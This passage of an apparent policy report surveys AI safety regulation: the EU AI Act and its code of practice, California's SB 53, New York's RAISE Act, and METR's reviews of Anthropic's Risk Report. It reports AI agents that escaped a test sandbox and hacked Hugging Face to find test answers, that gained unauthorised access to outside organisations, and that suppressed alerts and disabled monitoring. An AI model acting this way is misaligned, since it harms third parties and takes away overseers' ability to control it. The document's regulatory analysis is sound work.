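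The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have all wanted the same remedy. The statement also seems to conflict with the rankings, which put Anthropic first, though they can both be right, since the best of the nine companies earned a C+. But Anthropic drew the heaviest criticism for a promise that most of its competitors had made less clearly or not at all, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to promise little.

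### METR tests Anthropic's judgment of itself

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a practice of publishing more information. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report in which it estimates the danger from its models and explains why it went ahead. The company's judgment of itself therefore matters much more than before.

The second report appeared in August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model with access to important systems pursues its own aims, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the low rating with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models misbehaved.

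Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

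A rating based on limited capabilities will not last, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. A rating based on safeguards and alignment training could still hold for the next model. METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but rejected most of the argument based on safeguards and alignment training.

They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

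Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but could not inspect the systems it described. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed only minor wording and some methodology, and none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review be published, though a company with a veto could still block the next one.

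METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It again accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and found it plausible that they already had.

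The public cannot settle that disagreement. In the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it.

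## The European Union's code of practice backed by law

Governments could question a company that kept its Seoul promises poorly, but they had no power to make it answer. European lawmakers had already fought over a similar arrangement. In November 2023, six months before the Seoul summit, three governments proposed leaving the most capable models to self-regulation, and the dispute put the EU's whole AI Act at risk.

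### The self-regulation proposal of November 2023

The Commission drafted the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Two years later, Parliament also wanted rules for foundation models, the large general models that developers use to build products for such uses. According to GZERO Media, Parliament's version would have required the makers of generative models to undergo safety checks and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.

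France, Germany and Italy opposed any statutory rules for foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that their joint paper called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to Agence Europe, developers would have published technical sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. The three governments wanted no penalties at first but would have allowed sanctions later if companies broke the code. This was close to the bargain that Halfteck describes, but with the threat much further off.

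Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, objected that no outsider would check whether companies kept the code and nobody could penalise them for breaking it. It attributed the proposal to pressure from two developers of such models, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that the three governments' reversal could jeopardise the entire Act.

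The Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the requirements overall. Parliament insisted on binding duties, and negotiators reached a deal in December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, backed by a regulator and fines. The three governments had wanted a code of practice, and the Act lets developers use one to show that they meet these duties.

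### How the Act decides what a company owes

The rules for models work in five steps.

1. **Is the model general-purpose?** Commission guidelines give a rough test. The model must have taken more than 10^23 computing operations to train, and must be able to generate text, speech, images or video.
2. **Basic duties.** The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.
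3. **Does the model pose a systemic risk?** The Act presumes so if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.
4. **Added duties.** The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find flaws, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.
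5. **Proof.** The developer shows that it meets these duties, either by following the code or in some other way.

Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^25, and its developer would take on the added duties. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, so it covers more models. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, particularly as developers learn to train capable models with less of it, so the authority to designate smaller models matters.

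The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market. No British or American body discussed so far has that combination of powers by statute.

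The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers to enforce them for another year, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the gap. When Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, could only point out that requests for information and access would become mandatory that August.

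### The AI Pact

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the AI Pact as a voluntary initiative that invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations ahead of time. More than 100 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Pact's pledges in September 2024, but Apple and Meta did not.

The core pledges were to work on a strategy for governing AI, identify systems that the Act would probably classify as high-risk, and teach staff about AI. These suited a bank or a telecoms company preparing for the law better than a frontier lab deciding whether to release a model. Nobody seems to have publicly scored the Pact as Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments. The wording would make scoring hard, because after one meeting a company can truthfully report that it has worked on a strategy.

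The Pact had one advantage over the White House commitments. Companies could read the law they were preparing for, so work done early was unlikely to be wasted. For the same reason, any progress that signers made could simply be preparation they would have needed to do for the Act anyway.

### What a signature gives a company

Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models pose a systemic risk.

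The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that following the code involves less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. The Commission also takes commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories can still be penalized, however. Under the Act, only compliance with a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a company has met its duties, and the code is not such a standard.

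The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company that doesn't sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and access, because the Commission will know less about how the company works.

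The threat of a future law therefore does not affect a lab's decision to sign. In the earlier inequality, p0 and p1 are both 1. Signing can still change the cost of compliance. Suppose following the code would cost a lab €20 million a year, while its own compliance programme would cost €14 million plus €9 million in legal work to defend it. The lab would save €3 million by signing. If its own programme cost only €8 million, the total would be €17 million and the lab would refuse to sign.

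### Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations as signers of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It had listed 28 in April, but eight of those later dropped off the list and one new signer joined. All the large developers stayed. Critics had blamed the 2023 proposal on lobbying by Aleph Alpha and Mistral, both of which signed the code.

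xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. This suggests that xAI expected rules about disclosure and training data to cost it more than rules about catastrophic risk. Its signature is not strong evidence of careful practice, since the Future of Life Institute's experts gave the company an F a year later.

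Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. If the measures did go beyond the Act, Meta had a sensible reason to refuse, because it could follow the law without adopting them. The objection about legal uncertainty is harder to accept, since a company without the code must work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires. Major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either, according to Wikipedia's article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

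### What the safety chapter demands

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A signer must write a frontier safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must then use tiers it defined in advance to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if every risk is.

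Other commitments cover safeguards, the security of model weights, responsibility within the company and record-keeping. The code also sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident to the AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

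The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also sets a general standard of effort. Signers recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with a less advanced method. This makes it hard for a company to defend an old test once its competitors have a better one. The clause could matter a good deal if the AI Office enforces it, because Stelling and colleagues found most companies lagging far behind the best practices of others.

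The code is stricter about outside testing than the Seoul commitments, which allowed a company to have no outside testers. Signers of the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses a systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company still chooses the evaluators. California's law requires less, since a company only has to describe its use of outside assessors.

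The code would also have changed the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A signer must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 working days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report first. Google took roughly that long to publish its model card, so the public might not have learned anything sooner under the code. Signers also need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. But a regulator would have had a report and a deadline for it, and Google would have had to answer to that regulator before arguing about whether an "experimental" release counted.

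The code shares a weakness with the Seoul commitments because each company still defines the tiers that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The AI Office can challenge a company's definition but has no agreed level of risk to judge it against.

### The first requests for information

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 with a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe had reported earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

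Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published only sketchy summaries of their training data,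 or none, although they had been required to publish them for a year. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine it for not replying.

Virkkunen warned on 1 September that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply with the Act, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports. A British minister would have needed a new law to back up a similar warning.

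### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's security incidents gave the AI Office its first hard case. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

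Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. By late November the Commission had asked for more detail, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also wanted information on reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

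Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also treats how far the law reaches as an open question.

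The disagreement is over when the duty to manage a model's risks begins. If it begins only when the model goes on sale, the Act does not cover the earlier stage, when these agents did their damage. The safety chapter, which both companies signed, treats evaluation as integral to a model's entire lifecycle. The Commission can use this to argue that the companies knew testing could be dangerous and had accepted responsibility for it. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so breaking a promise in the code would not by itself justify a fine.

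Even if the companies defended themselves successfully on this point, their position would still differ from the one they have in Britain, because the Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, whatever it decides about the original incident.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU technology law. The resulting changes postponed rules for certain high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The omnibus also added a ban, effective December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

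Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on schedule, which is weak evidence that frontier labs can expect the EU to keep to its dates. But companies that prepared early for the high-risk rules paid for some of that work up to 16 months before they needed to, and may wait longer next time.

### Does the code dilute the law?

Critics argue that the code turns a binding law back into something close to self-regulation. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, measurable targets that would have let outsiders judge whether a company had met a commitment, and indicated that the final version would not include them either. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the draft made it voluntary for companies to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Once the Commission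 has accepted the code as adequate, it will find it awkward to punish a company that followed the code fully but still released a dangerous model.

Defenders of the code reply that the Act could not be applied without something like it. The Act tells developers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods but does not name them. If legislators had written the biology tests of 2023 into the statute, companies would now be running tests that no longer give useful results. The Commission can revise a code without amending the Act. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who drafted the safety chapter describe the code as one way of complying with some of the Act's obligations. Declining to sign does not reduce what the Act requires of Meta or any other company.

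The defenders have the better case on the code's wording. The safety chapter is more demanding than the Seoul commitments on outside testing, deadlines and incidents, and the legal duties behind it still apply to a company that withdraws its signature. The critics have a stronger case on verification. In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked for the means to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also asked the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

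Rules published in 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allow the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and to specify how the company must give access to it. Such an evaluation could show that a company's report was wrong, which further questions to the company may not. By its own account, the Commission had so far only asked questions in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic.

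## California and New York turn company safety policies into legal duties

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, seven months before the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. The state's first attempt, a stricter bill in 2024, would have let the state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and protect the model against theft. The developer would also have needed a way to turn off any model it directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

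The most important clause would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

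Wiener based his main argument on the companies' own promises. The state senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024, the day 16 companies announced the Seoul commitments, and the largest labs had already promised the White House they would test their models. When OpenAI opposed the bill that August, Wiener replied that the bill only asked large labs to do what they had already committed to doing. He also wanted to act before anyone was hurt. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes his complaint that, with technology, "we have a history" of waiting for harms to happen.

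His description of the bill was fair on testing but understated the rest. No company had promised to accept legally required outside audits or fines tied to its training costs, so a company could keep all its promises and still have reason to oppose the bill.

OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the matter and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta worried especially about open models, because a developer might be held responsible for what other people did with a model it had given away. Anthropic asked for changes in July and got several. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he did not fully endorse it.

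Maria Bustamante writes in a legal bulletin that Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed a planned state agency for frontier models and a penalty for perjury. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained. The assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

### The veto and the experts' report

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, giving two main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

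The objection about size has some merit, but a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test that limited its main duties to even fewer companies. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found a rough threshold easier to accept because the duties were lighter.

The veto message was also a threat of regulation. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. Companies could still expect a law, but probably one that would cost them less to comply with than SB 1047.

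On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state. Their final report came out in June 2025. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that report was the first to set out the "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain the means to verify what the companies say. It is partly meant to produce evidence for later laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, had also co-led the experts' report and has since joined Anthropic.

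Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around this approach. The law firm Steptoe notes that the final text lacks the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The experts' report and the lobbying both pushed toward a milder bill, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. OpenAI lobbied against even the milder bill, while Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

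AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, in which legislators justified the law partly by finding that the major developers had already made voluntary safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Voluntary action thus gave legislators a model to copy and made it hard for companies to argue that the duties were impractical, whereas in the simple inequality it makes a law less likely.

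### How SB 53 works

The law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers, and only they face the law's civil penalties. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report and notify the state of serious incidents.

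A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the dangers of using its own models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or require any particular safeguard. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

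The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. These rules supply most of the definitions that British parliamentarians asked Google for in the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google could not easily have kept that model available to the public for three weeks without a card.

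Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

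- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

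Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general without retaliation. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any report. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This protection does not cover an engineer in another department who notices a problem, though California's general whistleblower law may still help.

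Violations cost up to $1 million each, depending on their severity, and only the attorney general can sue to recover the money.

### When breaking a promise becomes unlawful

Before the law applied, little followed when a company breached its own safety policy. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that in August 2025 xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the safety policy the company had just published. An independent watchdog publicised the breach, but no AI law required xAI to follow its policy.

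OpenAI faced a similar accusation five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

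OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed this model lacked.

Under a voluntary framework, each side would simply have kept its own reading, but under SB 53 the attorney general could ask a judge to decide what the sentence meant. If the judge agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework, and possibly another $1 million for misleading the public about its compliance. Good faith would be a defence only to the second charge. An employee who knew the safeguards were missing could report it with legal protection.

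But OpenAI could rewrite the sentence before its next release, because SB 53 in effect holds a company only to the promises in its current framework. A company must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking this part of the law.

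The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court itself, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced no action over that release. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second allegation, which the group made in September. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not published them for its new Astra models. This dispute should be easier to settle than the first, because it depends mainly on whether a document exists.

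### The Hugging Face attack

The first major incident after the law took effect probably fell outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test.

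KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state. The law covers loss of control only where someone dies or is injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is less certain. The exclusion belongs only to the clause on deception and covers tests designed to provoke deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the clause applies to agents that secretly left their test environment, but would also have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

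A different disclosure, made by OpenAI in October, may fit the clause better. The company reported that agents it used internally, outside any test, had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents deceived the company in doing so, and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot find out whether it did, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

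For the same reason, nobody outside government can say how many reports companies have filed in the law's first eleven months. The office must begin publishing anonymised, aggregated figures on 1 January 2027. These figures will leave out incidents that companies judged too minor to report.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong and that his work was not finished. By September he was calling it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

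In August, OpenAI also asked California for a stronger law that would require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He thought such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from newer rivals, which would struggle to pay for the staff and technology needed to comply.

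This is the motive of raising rivals' costs that Innes and Sam describe. It would be weak under the present law, since companies with less than $500 million in revenue escape most of the duties, but it would matter more if legislators lowered that figure. Another, simpler explanation is that OpenAI had already paid for its new safeguards, which it said had caused great cost and delay to its research, so it had less to lose from a law that required them of everyone.

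### California sues under older laws

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his department was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with state law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

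He sued under two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

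Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap shows that a subpoena can uncover incidents that neither voluntary disclosure nor SB 53 had made public.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

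Under the older laws, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the alleged violations, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The fine under the unfair competition law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. But the state could count violations in several ways, including by the number of people misled.

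The unfair competition law also covers deceptive statements, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins, a company could be liable in California for a deceptive voluntary promise even if no AI law required the company to make it. That would make such promises more valuable to the public, but companies might make fewer of them.

### New York and Illinois

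New York's bill also changed from a ban on dangerous releases to a duty of disclosure. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

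Hochul signed the amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. They replaced the act's whole text with one based largely on SB 53 and removed the ban on release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum fines by 90%. A company can now owe up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act now uses California's revenue threshold and list of critical incidents.

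Several differences remain, as the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
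| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add reporting duties | None | Yes, by regulation |
| Registration | None | A statement renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| First public figures on incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 |

If in 2027 OpenAI breaks its promise about safeguards for high-risk cyber models, New York's attorney general will also be able to sue, and the penalty for a second breach could be three times as large as for the first. New York's wording on frameworks is also slightly stricter, because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. This gives the state a better argument against a framework as ambiguous as OpenAI's.

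The most important difference may be that New York's office can make rules. It can, for example, require more information after an incident without returning to the legislature, while California's agencies can mostly only recommend changes. New York's office also gets its money from the companies it supervises, so it doesn't have to compete with other state programs for funding.

Illinois became the third state to turn company safety policies into legal duties on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. This requirement restores one of the parts of SB 1047 that California had given up. Incident disclosure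 and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

### Are the state laws too weak, or too many?

The fines are small for these companies. A maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can face one, and far less for OpenAI or Google. Under the EU's AI Act, that smallest company could owe €15 million. If a safeguard costs $20 million and omitting it counts as a single violation, the fine alone doesn't make the safeguard worth its cost to the company.

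Defenders of the laws can answer that fines for repeated violations add up, and that a public finding of dishonesty would hurt a company with customers and investors well beyond the fine. The Future of Life Institute noticed fuller safety frameworks from companies before the legal deadlines, which suggests that they take these laws seriously anyway. But EU rules with larger fines had deadlines approaching at the same time, which may also explain the change.

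A harder problem is that companies largely write their own duties. The attorney general can more easily prove a breach of a specific promise, so a cautious lawyer will advise replacing "will" with "may consider". Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such language even before the law applied. The Carnegie study defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for legislators to fix the right precautions now, and that they can learn from disclosure what to require later. That works only if the state learns enough. The study recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, obtain sufficient information on serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

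Companies and their lawyers more often complain about having to follow different rules in each state. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump made the same objection in a December 2025 order, which directed federal agencies to challenge some state AI laws to avoid "50 discordant" standards.

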